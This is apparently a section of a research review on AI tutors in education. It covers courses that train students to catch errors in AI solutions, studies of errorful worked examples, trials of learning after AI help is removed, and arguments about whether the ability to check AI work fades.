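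A tutor asked to check the pulley solution could follow the second suggestion by quoting a textbook's moment of inertia for a solid disc, without saying whether the solution is right. The student would then have to compare the solution with the textbook. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of second opinion with learners.

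## Courses that teach students to check AI solutions

Even a well-designed AI tutor will make some errors that only the student can catch. Some university instructors have begun to teach students to check AI solutions, usually by giving them one and asking what is wrong with it. Most have measured marks or confidence, and few have counted the errors students found.

### A lesson on integration and on checking

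Borges and colleagues asked 127 students at a business school in Coimbra, Portugal, to solve an unfamiliar integral with AI help. The students had so far learned only elementary integrals and integration by parts. In this first attempt, they worked in 32 groups, each group chose its own AI tools, and the teacher gave no help. The students then had a lesson on the method, partial fractions.

The researchers scored each solution out of 100 and counted 70 or more as correct or mostly correct. Five groups (15.6%) reached that score, 13 had minor errors and 14 had significant ones. The scores depended mainly on the working, and groups often left out steps or reasons, so some may have copied a correct answer and still scored poorly. The 15.6% therefore doesn't show how many groups accepted a wrong answer.

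Observers saw groups scroll past the explanations to the final expression. One group tried two apps, got different results and didn't know which to pick because "both look logical". Differentiating each result would have shown whether it was correct.

The teacher then explained partial fractions from the beginning, along with four ways to check an AI's work:

- Differentiate the answer and see whether the original function comes back.
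- Check that the equations used to find the unknown numerators are consistent.
- Break a long question to the AI into smaller steps, and check each one.
- Compare the AI's answer with that of a program that calculates by fixed rules.

Afterwards the groups solved the same integral again without AI or any other help. 74.2% produced a correct or mostly correct solution, and the median score rose from 40.5 to 90. The paper reports 32 groups, but 74.2% fits 23 out of 31. Some groups clearly used the checks. One differentiated its result, saw that it did not match the original function, and looked for a mistake in its partial fractions.

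Repetition alone can't explain such a large improvement, so the lesson as a whole very probably helped. But the study can't show that learning to check caused the improvement, because the same lesson also taught the method, which would have led to improvement by itself. The marking scheme gave no points for checking, and the second attempt included no AI solution to check.

The study also had no control group, and the groups had already spent time on that integral and seen AI solutions to it. With four classes, the researchers could have taught two the method alone and two the method with the checks. They could then have asked all four to judge a mix of correct and incorrect AI solutions to new integrals, and compared the two pairs of classes to measure the value of the checks.

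In a later exercise that was closer to real use, each group had a week to invent an integral of the same type and solve it with AI. Of the 30 groups that submitted one, 24 met the requirements with a correct solution. The results don't show whether these groups had to correct the AI along the way.

### Critiquing AI solutions in engineering and business courses

*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes exams in a mechanics of materials course, which covers how loads deform and break solid parts. Each exam had two ordinary problems and two AI solutions to critique. The plan was to include correct, subtly wrong and fundamentally flawed solutions without telling students which was which. Half the class critiqued AI solutions to the problems that the other half solved.

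Over two midterms, students averaged 21.2 out of 25 on the critiques and 19.1 on the ordinary problems. They did better on the critique version of seven of the eight questions. On the eighth, about how stress concentrates in a bar, critiques averaged 18.0 and ordinary answers 21.3. Rape had asked the AI for a partly correct solution to that question but judged the result fundamentally flawed.

High marks for critique don't necessarily mean that students caught the errors. A student who accepts everything would presumably lose no marks on a correct solution, and Rape acknowledges that students may have relied on solutions that were mostly right. The marking scheme scored error identification separately, but the published results include only total marks, so they don't show how often students caught errors.

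Rape produced the flawed solutions by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, to solve a problem so that it was "85% correct" and to list the errors separately. In one published example, two rods support a rigid beam that turns on a pin, and all three entries in Claude's list of errors contain a mistake:

- Claude listed its equation for the turning forces as wrong, but the "correct" version is the same equation with every sign reversed.
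- Claude had used d² for the area of a round rod instead of πd²/4, and noted that this made the stresses too large. A larger area makes them too small.
- Claude rightly noted that it had ignored how the rods stretch, but its correction has both stretching equally. When a rigid beam turns on a pin, the rod farther from the pin stretches more.

The solution also leaves out the force from the pin, an error that isn't on the list. Rape marked the exams personally, but an instructor who used such a list as an answer key would penalise students for correct critiques. Instructors who ask a model to plant errors need to identify the errors on their own.

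*Using a Generative AI Assignment to Promote Verification and Conceptual Understanding* (DeSimone, 2026) describes a critique assignment in a statics course at George Washington University. Students asked ChatGPT for shear and moment diagrams, which show how the internal force and the bending vary along a loaded beam. They then had to find its mistakes and guide it to a correct result without giving it the answer. Most of the mistakes were wrong signs or misread images. Students did the assignment after the lectures on the topic and two sets of homework.

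Students' average confidence that they could identify and communicate errors in such a diagram rose from 3.6 to 4.6 out of 5. But they were also preparing for an exam on the material, which alone could have raised their confidence. The surveys were anonymous, with 72 responses before and 60 after, so DeSimone couldn't track individual students. Confidence is also a poor measure of the ability to detect errors, since the engineering students surveyed by Deutsch and Oca were mostly confident regardless of whether they were right.

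*Integrating Generative AI into Teaching Linear Programming* (Yoo and Kim, 2026) describes an online operations management course in which students solved three problems by hand before using AI. Linear programming finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity, such as revenue, within a set of linear limits. The AI tools usually set up the problems correctly but then made mistakes on the graph, and only 41 of the 82 answers students reported were right. In one problem, 10x + 25y had to be at least 350, but several AI answers were x = 5 and y = 5, which gives only 175. A student could catch that error in seconds by substituting the numbers.

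The students' own solutions were right only 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the question, so a disagreement with the AI didn't show which was wrong. Students who asked follow-up questions were more likely to end up with a correct answer, although further questions sometimes led the AI to change a correct answer. Yoo and Kim didn't track how students revised their own work or report how often students caught the AI's errors.

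In Gartner's *The Required Use of AI on Engineering Economics Homework* (2026), students used AI to check their own work. Engineering students at Campbell University write up problems in a set format that ends with two checks. They substitute the answer back into their equations, then test whether it is sensible, for example by estimating it another way. On selected homework problems, Gartner had them replace these checks by asking AI to solve the problem and comparing its solution with theirs.

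Gartner also supplied the correct numerical answers, so students could tell whether the AI's result was right by comparing the two. This may have taught them where AI tends to go wrong, and several wrote afterwards that the AI had often made mistakes. But the comparison replaced practice in the two checks that would work without an answer key. Students became significantly more confident in using AI, but their belief that they knew how to evaluate its output did not change significantly.

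The table adds the power-engineering class in *VArsity* for comparison.

| Course | Students | Outcome measured | Detection rate published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics of materials (Rape) | 24 | Exam marks | No |
| Statics (DeSimone) | 68 enrolled | Confidence, reflective essays | No |
| Linear programming (Yoo and Kim) | 35 | Accuracy of AI and students, opinions | No |
| Engineering economics (Gartner) | 18 | Opinions, confidence | No |
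| Power engineering (*VArsity*) | 30 | Errors found | Yes, 56% |

The power-engineering course had set the same kind of task in 2023, when most students found GPT-4's errors. The 2025 class had much more trouble identifying ChatGPT o1's errors. The two classes may have differed in other ways, but instructors who reuse old AI solutions are probably training students on errors that are easier to identify than the ones they will meet.

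### Using the skill on a new solution

In *Probing AI-generated physics solutions and preparing students to critique them*, Borse, Bralin and colleagues (2026) tested whether practice in critique helps students with solutions they haven't seen before. They studied 24 lab groups in an introductory physics course. Fifteen groups solved a problem about a sphere rolling down a slope. The other nine critiqued an AI solution to that problem, guided by 15 questions on areas such as the choice of physical principles and the mathematical steps. Both activities took about 30 minutes.

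All the groups then judged a solution by OpenAI's o4-mini to a harder problem, about a small sphere rolling inside a spinning bowl. The solution set up much of the physics correctly, but it gave only a rough description in place of the numerical calculation needed for the graph, and it used an angle without defining it clearly.

Many of the groups that had solved the first problem accepted this solution, largely because it looked polished, while several others objected because of their own misconceptions. Several of the groups that had practised critique noticed the skipped calculation, and others pointed out the undefined angle.

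Borse and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, and they don't report how many groups noticed each fault. Whole lab sections did one activity or the other, so the sections may have differed from the start. The final judgement also used the same five categories as the practice questions, so the critique groups had already practised using them. The faults they noticed were mainly omissions, such as undefined symbols, which a student can spot without knowing whether the equation is right.

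A study of younger pupils had a larger comparison group and measured how they judged AI answers. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues gave a two-hour workshop to pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practised improving questions and judging replies. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, and half of these questions left out information it needed to answer well.

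Pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up 59% of the time when they used one of the incomplete questions, compared with 28% for the others. They also distinguished better between complete and incomplete questions when judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers scored 11.4 out of 20 on average, compared with 10.3 for the others.

The poor answers in this study were mostly vague or incomplete, so it doesn't show whether the workshop would help pupils catch one wrong step in a fluent answer. Which classes attended depended on school timetables, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test. Puppart and Aru (2025), whom Clerc and colleagues cite, found that a short course on AI did not reduce overreliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

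Students may learn less from watching an instructor use AI than from practising. In the Boston University course, Geng and colleagues gave one section nine demonstrations of 10 to 15 minutes each, two of them on testing how well models solve problems. Of the 60 students who attended at least one, 25 said the demonstrations had at least somewhat changed how they used AI, and 21 reported no change. Many wanted the demonstrations to connect more closely to the coursework. The researchers consider the comparison of grades with the other sections uninformative because the sections differed in too many ways.

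### Worked examples that contain errors

A worked example is a fully solved problem that students study before they solve similar ones. Long before AI tutors existed, educational psychologists tested whether it helps to include some examples with errors.

Große and Renkl (2007) gave learners either correct solutions to probability problems or a mixture of correct and incorrect ones. Learners who already knew more did better on unfamiliar problems after studying the mixture, while those who knew little did better after studying only correct solutions. Highlighting the errors helped the weaker learners but not the stronger ones, perhaps because the stronger learners could find the errors themselves.

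Other studies found that beginners can benefit too. In school algebra, Barbieri and Booth (2016) found that incorrect examples were particularly helpful for students with little prior knowledge. Materials of this kind usually tell students which solutions are wrong and ask them to explain why, so students can put their effort into understanding a common mistake instead of finding it.

The explanation that comes with an error also matters. Stark, Kopp and Fischer randomly assigned 153 medical students to worked cases with or without errors. Within each group, some received detailed feedback and others only the correct result. Students learned to diagnose best from cases with errors and detailed feedback, regardless of their prior knowledge or the time they spent. This suggests that good feedback can partly make up for a beginner's lack of knowledge.

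An AI tutor doesn't mark or explain its real errors, and beginners seem to benefit least from errors presented that way. The mathematics trial by Steinbach and colleagues is a partial exception, since learners whose feedback was always wrong still learned more than those who got no feedback. But the errors in that feedback were frequent enough to arouse suspicion. The older studies also measured how well students learned the subject, and a student who has learned why one marked solution is wrong may still miss an unmarked error in another.

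### Basics first, then an attempt, then critique

Together, these studies suggest teaching students the basic method first, then having them attempt a problem themselves, and only then asking them to critique an AI solution to it. Knowing the method lets them follow the AI's steps, and their own attempt gives them something independent to compare with its solution. Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, but apparently not the whole sequence with AI solutions.

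Teaching the basics first has the best support, although the evidence is indirect. In Große and Renkl's study, weaker learners did better with correct solutions only. In Suárez and González's study, trainee physics teachers who struggled with the integrals could not judge the AI's working. Borges and colleagues also recommend teaching the basics before students use AI independently, but their students used AI before the lesson because the researchers wanted them to struggle with the problem first. No class had the lesson first, so the study cannot show which order is better.

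The evidence for attempting a problem first is weaker. In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence* (2026), 49% of the students in two courses said that whether they consulted AI before, during or after group work made a big difference to their learning, and another 41% said it sometimes did. These are opinions, and the students may be wrong. In the small trial by Stamatakis and colleagues, master's students who answered before seeing GPT-4o's answers were less affected by its errors.

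In the physics labs, many groups accepted a polished solution even after solving a related problem. This suggests that students need practice in critiquing solutions as well as in solving problems. It wasn't a test of whether attempting the same problem first helps, because the groups hadn't attempted the problem whose solution they judged. A proper test would randomly assign students to attempt a problem before or after reading an AI solution to it, with the same known errors in both cases.

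The studies of worked examples also suggest an order for the critique exercises. An instructor teaching partial fractions could start with a wrong solution whose error is marked and explained, then ask students to find an unmarked error in another. After that, students could judge a set of solutions without knowing how many are wrong. The set should include correct solutions so that students can't do well by objecting to everything. The statics students knew to expect mistakes from ChatGPT, so their assignment gave them little practice in deciding that an answer was right.

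## Studies that test learners after the AI is taken away

Students need some knowledge of the subject to judge an AI solution, so it matters how much they learn from an AI tutor. Researchers usually measure this by having one group practise with AI and another without it, then giving both the same test without AI. Practice scores don't reliably measure learning, because the AI may have done part of the work.

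A test taken without the AI doesn't measure whether learners can catch errors, since someone who solves every problem may still accept a tutor's wrong step. In two of the main experiments, the AI was given the correct solutions in advance, so learners had no errors to catch.

### An open chatbot and a hint-giving tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, which involved nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 at a high school in Turkey. Each class had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

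The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot. A third group had a GPT-4 tutor that had the teachers' solutions and a list of common mistakes, and was told to give hints but never the full solution. The table shows the estimated average scores out of 100.

| Practice | Score in practice | Score on the exam |
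|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hint-giving tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam than students who had no AI. Because the average exam score was low, the 17% drop amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, or about 0.19 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 1 to 10 points.

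The hint-giving tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. Students in both AI groups judged their own learning poorly. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they had.

### How much of the harm came from the chatbot's errors

Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of cases and made an arithmetic error in 8%. Current models would do far better on school mathematics, but students in this trial could have learned a lot that was false.

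The researchers found no significant sign that the chatbot's errors of method had misled students. If they had, students with the chatbot should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions it often got wrong. The researchers conclude that students mostly copied the chatbot's answers without learning how to get them.

According to the trial's own regression, a chatbot that made no mistakes would still have lowered exam scores by 3.5 points. Errors at the observed rates add about 2 points, which brings the total close to the 5.4 that students lost. This would make errors responsible for more than a third of the harm, but the estimate is very imprecise. The effect of errors of method alone could be anything from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2. Copying is probably the main explanation, but the trial cannot rule out a sizeable role for errors.

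The practice scores are better evidence of whether students noticed the errors. In the regression estimates, students with the chatbot scored about 36 points higher than students without AI on a problem that it always got right, and about 9 points lower on a problem where it always used a wrong method. Arithmetic slips lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, although high-school students could have caught many of the slips by redoing the calculation. Bastani and colleagues take this as further evidence of copying, and say that students were either unable to detect the errors or unwilling to check. The scores don't show how often students noticed errors, because a student could notice one and still be unable to solve the problem.

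### Losses with an AI that was never wrong

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. AI errors cannot explain any loss in these experiments. In the first, people worked through twelve fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some of them, chosen at random, had a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solution to each problem and would give it if they typed "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. The second experiment repeated this with improvements, and the third used reading comprehension.

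| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, no earlier AI | Solved alone, after using AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 74% | 57% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 77% | 71% | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | −0.42 |

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), a review of this research, gives a drop of about 0.42 for the three experiments together, but that figure comes from the reading experiment alone. The second experiment is the best guide for mathematics. The first excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more people who were bad at fractions. The second experiment screened people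 with a short test before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank to 0.20.

Some of the loss came from participants giving up. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The difference in the second experiment was smaller and not significant. Participants knew that wrong answers would not affect their pay, so they had little reason to persist.

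These adults could already do simple fractions, and the session lasted about 15 minutes. The results therefore show how people behave just after losing AI help, which may have little to do with what a student retains from a semester of learning with AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested whether making help more expensive would protect learning. They had 124 American graduates solve logic puzzles in which five clues determine the order of six objects. Everyone worked alone at the start and again at the end. During the 20 minutes in between, one group had no help, and the other two could pay a simulated AI, which was always right, to show them the correct position of a randomly chosen object. Each request cost 1.5 cents in one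 group and 2.7 cents in the other, and each solved puzzle earned 15 cents.

| Group | Requests per person | Gain in objects correctly placed per minute | Seconds per puzzle at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 1.95 | 92 |
| Expensive help | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 |
| Cheap help | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 |

All three groups were about equally accurate at the end, but the cheap-help group was significantly slower. That group also requested more help and improved less, but the evidence for these differences is weak because they are significant only in a one-sided test at the 10% level, a much easier standard to meet than the usual one. The price of help also differed by only about a cent, which makes this a mild test of the idea.

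### Trials that found gains or no loss

Few studies of AI in education can establish cause and effect. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, examined more than 800 papers relevant to schools and found strong causal evidence in only 20. Among those, effects on tests taken without AI were mixed.

University students have learned more with AI in some trials. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes randomly allowed some of 211 undergraduates to use ChatGPT during a learning task. According to Fan, students with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided, supervised test, and most of that gain remained a week later.

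Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a similar gain of 0.23 among 334 university students preparing for an exam that rewarded good performance. This was a laboratory experiment on economics with a tutor based on GPT-4 (summarized in *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*). The comparison group had only the textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start did significantly better than those who had to read on their own first. This suggests that delaying help does not always improve learning, although reading a chapter first is different from attempting a problem first.

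In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, students also learned more from a purpose-built AI tutor than in a college class, but that trial doesn't show what happens when students add AI to their usual practice.

Other studies detected no difference. At UMass Amherst, Christian Rojas taught two sections of an upper-level economics course, encouraging the 29 students in one to use AI and barring the 28 in the other from using it. Exam scores and final grades did not differ measurably, but a study this small would reliably detect only a gap of about 0.75 standard deviations or more. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* also reports no significant difference in an introductory marketing course whose AI tutor drew on the course materials.

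Incentives may explain some of the disagreement. In the Turkish classes, practice scores counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer could raise a grade immediately. The economics students were rewarded for doing well on the exam, so they had a reason to use the tutor to understand the material. The type of help may also matter. The Turkish students were practising topics their teachers had already covered, and a chatbot that solves the exercises removes that practice, whereas an explanation helps a student who is reading an unfamiliar chapter. Both explanations are guesses, because none of these trials varied the incentives or the stage of learning while keeping the AI the same.

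Tests given soon after practice may also miss losses that appear later. Fan describes a 2025 trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which those who studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later.

### A university tutor that few students opened

The largest university trial measured final course grades, which can include homework that students did with AI, and did not include a test taken without AI. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 University of Maryland undergraduates taught by 30 instructors in autumn 2025, and randomly chose which instructors would offer the university's GPT-4o tutor.

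*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, reports that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course. Across all the courses the estimate was 0.29, which was significant only at the 10% level. The abstract gives only the larger figure. Students with access also took part much less in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations. Grades fell more than twice as much among students whose parents had not been to college as among the rest.

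Only about 15% of the students with access ever used the tutor, and around 40% of those used it only once. If these users accounted for the whole drop in grades, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. That would take a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which isn't believable. Either access to the tutor affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades.

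The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that many of Liu, Sweet and colleagues' main claims are "at best, unsupported". Bartanen would have expected no effect from so little use, and considers the low use to be the most important finding. The tutor also did little tutoring, since only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer and the others left it giving answers directly. Liu, Sweet and colleagues limit their conclusions to the tool as the university set it up.

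Others have read the trial as proof of harm. In *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, the pseudonymous blogger L O L G O P (2026) writes that grades fell even among students who never used the tool, and suggests that its presence made AI use seem expected. This is possible, because students had other AI tools, and an official one might have encouraged them to use ChatGPT more. But the fall in grades would then come from a change in attitudes towards AI, and would not show that the tutor taught badly.

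Chance differences between instructors could also explain the results. Fifteen instructors had the tutor and 15 did not (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*), so a few strict markers in one group, or a few who set fewer online activities, could noticeably shift the averages. Instructors also knew which group they were in. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, said "we don't have clear findings from the study", and the university has held off on a wider release (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*).

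In the usage records, about 74% of requests to the tutor were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. So most students who used the tutor had no attempt of their own in the conversation to compare with its reply.

### Patterns among learners who chose how to use the AI

Fan separates trials that randomly assign the kind of help, as in the Turkish classes, from those that randomly assign only access to AI, because people with access choose how to use it. In the second kind, a comparison between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints is therefore not random.

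Liu, Christian and colleagues made such a comparison in their second fractions experiment, based on what people said about their own use.

| Group | Share of those with AI | Final problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI, mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% |
| Had AI, asked for hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Had AI, did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| Had no AI | – | 77% |

The loss was concentrated among people who asked for answers. But people who had the AI and ignored it did 12 points better than people who never had it. They can't have learned fractions from an AI they didn't use, so that gap probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups. Such differences could also explain part of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints. The groups had scored about the same on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy problems and could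 not have detected differences in skill well.

The logic-puzzle experiment has the same limitation. Later, the 49 people who had asked for help placed 3.4 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.9 for the 75 who had not, but 42 of those 75 had no help available. People who worked longer on their own before asking improved more, while the number of requests made no clear difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the effect of help depends on whether it replaces a person's own reasoning. Another likely explanation is that people who found the puzzles hard asked sooner and improved less.

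In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students who had ChatGPT explain concepts kept their gains after they lost access to it, while those who had it write text did not. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference among programmers. This agreement makes the pattern more credible, but self-selection could explain it in each study, because learners who choose to ask for explanations may differ from those who don't.

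Some studies of unaided performance have no random assignment. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese students in grades 7 to 12 for 30 months. Students began using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in their scores with changes among students who had not started. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between students, such as ability, but not for other changes that coincide with starting to use AI. For example, losing interest in school could lead a student both to start using AI and to fall behind.

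Within six months of starting to use AI, students' homework scores rose by 18% and their time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, according to The Decoder. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20%, so a student who would have scored 75 would get 60. This is a much larger loss than in the Turkish trial. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell by 18% and 24%, with the full loss appearing only after about two years. The study lasted 30 months, so only students who started in the first few months could be followed for that long, and these early adopters may differ from the rest.

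About 80% of the AI users finished their homework unusually fast and scored highly on it, which suggests that the AI did the work. Most of the loss was in this group. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little, and had not been stronger students to begin with. Miller (2026), in *AI's learning penalty is avoidable*, concludes that AI need not harm learning if students keep putting in the time. But students chose how long to spend, so those who kept up their hours may have been more motivated, and making the others spend longer might not give the same result.

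Supervised exams can also reveal losses that don't show up in unsupervised work. Fan describes a 2026 study by Rismanchian and others of 3.2 million interactions on an adaptive-learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily do for them. Their results fell on supervised tests of what they remembered, while their unsupervised results rose.

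Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 people who practised competitive programming on the website Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so he or she inferred it from practice records, using signs such as solving more problems on the first try. These signs are uncertain, since people also solve more on the first try as they improve. Among most users, stronger signs of AI use went with slightly slower growth in skill, about 6% less than the average gain. Among those who had qualified for contests that ban AI, there was no significant link. Yao favours the explanation that the qualifying rounds admit people who use AI to support their practice and filter out those who let it do the practice for them. People preparing for a contest without AI may also have more reason to practise without it.

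## Tests of whether the ability to check fades

In the Turkish trial and the American fractions experiments, people solved fewer problems alone after using AI, but none of these studies tested whether they had also become worse at catching errors.

### Why checking might depend on doing the work

Osano argues that students learn to judge mathematical results largely by doing routine work themselves. A common proposal for mathematics courses would give that work to AI and leave students to judge the results. Working out many limits by hand teaches a student roughly what a sensible answer looks like and where the working tends to go wrong. A student who has given every limit to an AI tutor may not recognise those mistakes, having made few of them. Lisanne Bainbridge made a similar point in 1983, arguing that automation leaves people to catch the machine's failures but removes the practice that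 taught them how.

Osano proposes two principles. "Construct before you delegate" means students should build up the concepts and procedures for a type of work before they routinely hand it to AI. "Let verification set the ceiling" means they should hand over only work they can check independently. This limit depends on the task, so a student might safely let AI do routine integrals but not choose the model for a fishery.

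The principles can conflict. A student who can differentiate can check an integral without knowing how to find one, so the second principle seems to let AI do the integral, while the first does not. Osano answers that besides substituting a result back, the student must be able to interpret it and relate it to the problem. The example also suggests that the ability to check would fade unevenly. Letting AI integrate should do little harm to a student's ability to check by differentiating, but letting it differentiate as well would remove the practice that ability depends on.

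Osano presents this as an untested theoretical proposal. It leaves open whether students need to do so much by hand or whether courses have simply always taught that way.

### The calculator precedent

Osano accepts that calculators did not destroy pupils' grasp of arithmetic, and that computer algebra did not do similar damage at university, although teachers had feared both. Mental arithmetic suffered, but schools began to teach more number sense, and pupils who had already learned the basics lost little understanding. The same could happen with AI tutors.

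Osano replies that calculators were safe because pupils learned arithmetic first and because the machines could do so little. Students still had to set up problems and write proofs themselves. An AI tutor offers a plausible version of all this work, and unlike a calculator, it can be wrong without any sign that it has gone beyond what it does well.

This is a good reason not to rely on the calculator precedent, but it doesn't show that AI tutors will do harm. Courses can still require students to set up problems and write proofs without AI, and supervised exams give students a reason to learn to do both. The precedent is also mostly about whether pupils could still do mathematics. People seldom need to catch a calculator's mistakes, so decades of calculator use are little evidence of whether people will stay able to catch a tutor's.

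### A skill that needs upkeep

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, treat the skill of checking as a stock that shrinks without practice or training. If it shrinks by 10% in each period, a skill of 1 falls to 0.73 after three periods. In their model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automatic checker. Practice costs money, and extra human skill adds less when a better checker is working. The organisation therefore keeps up less practice as the checker improves, which leaves its staff less prepared when the checker fails.

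| Automatic checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with assumed costs and rates of forgetting, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't predict the size of the effect. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the organisation notices the failure and starts retraining at once. A student who accepts a tutor's wrong answer doesn't notice the error, and so has no reason to resume practising.

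Some safety rules require recent practice, however well the automation has worked, because skill can fade without use. A licensed reactor operator in the United States must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the license active, and an airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

In the model, people start with a skill they can lose. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. A physics student who uses AI throughout a course on electromagnetism might lose some ability to check first-year mechanics and never learn to check electromagnetism. A test on only one of these subjects would miss one of the two effects.

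### Two measures of what AI use leaves behind

Trattner proposes two measures for tools that help people judge claims, and both could apply to students judging solutions. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is how much better or worse people later judge new items without AI if they practised with it than if they spent the time another way. The Tool-Removal Cost is the difference between people's performance with and without the tool straight after the practice.

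In a hypothetical test, one group of students spends a month checking solutions with AI, another checks solutions without AI, and a third does something unrelated. Two weeks later, all three groups look for errors in new solutions, without AI.

| Earlier practice | Wrong solutions detected later (invented) | Effect of AI practice by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 40% | – |
| Without AI | 50% | −10 points |
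| None | 38% | +2 points |

The AI group lost 10 points relative to students who practised without AI, but gained 2 points relative to those who didn't practise. Depending on the comparison, a newspaper could report that AI practice harms checking or that it does no harm. With 100 students per group, and detection rates that typically vary by 25 points between students, each difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The 10-point loss would therefore be fairly clear, but the 2-point gain could easily be chance.

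These figures can't show whether anyone's skill faded without the students' starting scores. If every group began at 36%, the AI group improved by 4 points. If every group began at 45%, the AI group fell by 5 points, but the students who did nothing fell by 7, so ordinary forgetting could explain the drop.

To measure the Tool-Removal Cost, the researchers could test the AI group straight after the month of practice, with AI available on a random half of the items. If the group detected 75% of errors with AI and 42% without it, the cost would be 33 points. A large cost may reflect a good tool rather than dependence, because students who had never used the tool might gain just as much from it. Trattner warns against reading the cost as lost skill.

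Either measure is hard to get right in practice. In a study that Trattner describes, 552 American adults practised judging health claims, some with AI and some by checking sources themselves. The two AI groups were 19 and 28 points more accurate on new claims with AI than without it, but the claims with AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the gap. Results from about eight days later did not establish whether showing the AI's verdict before or after the evidence affected unaided judgement. The AI was also always correct, so participants had no AI errors to catch.

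### Programmers who never learned to debug

The best evidence on error-finding after AI use comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers completed two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant built on GPT-4o that could write correct code for both tasks. All the programmers could search the web during the tasks, and they then took a quiz without AI.

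The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper reports this gap as a 17% drop, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The gap was largest on debugging and smallest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, and each type had only about five of the 14 questions, so the ranking could be partly luck.

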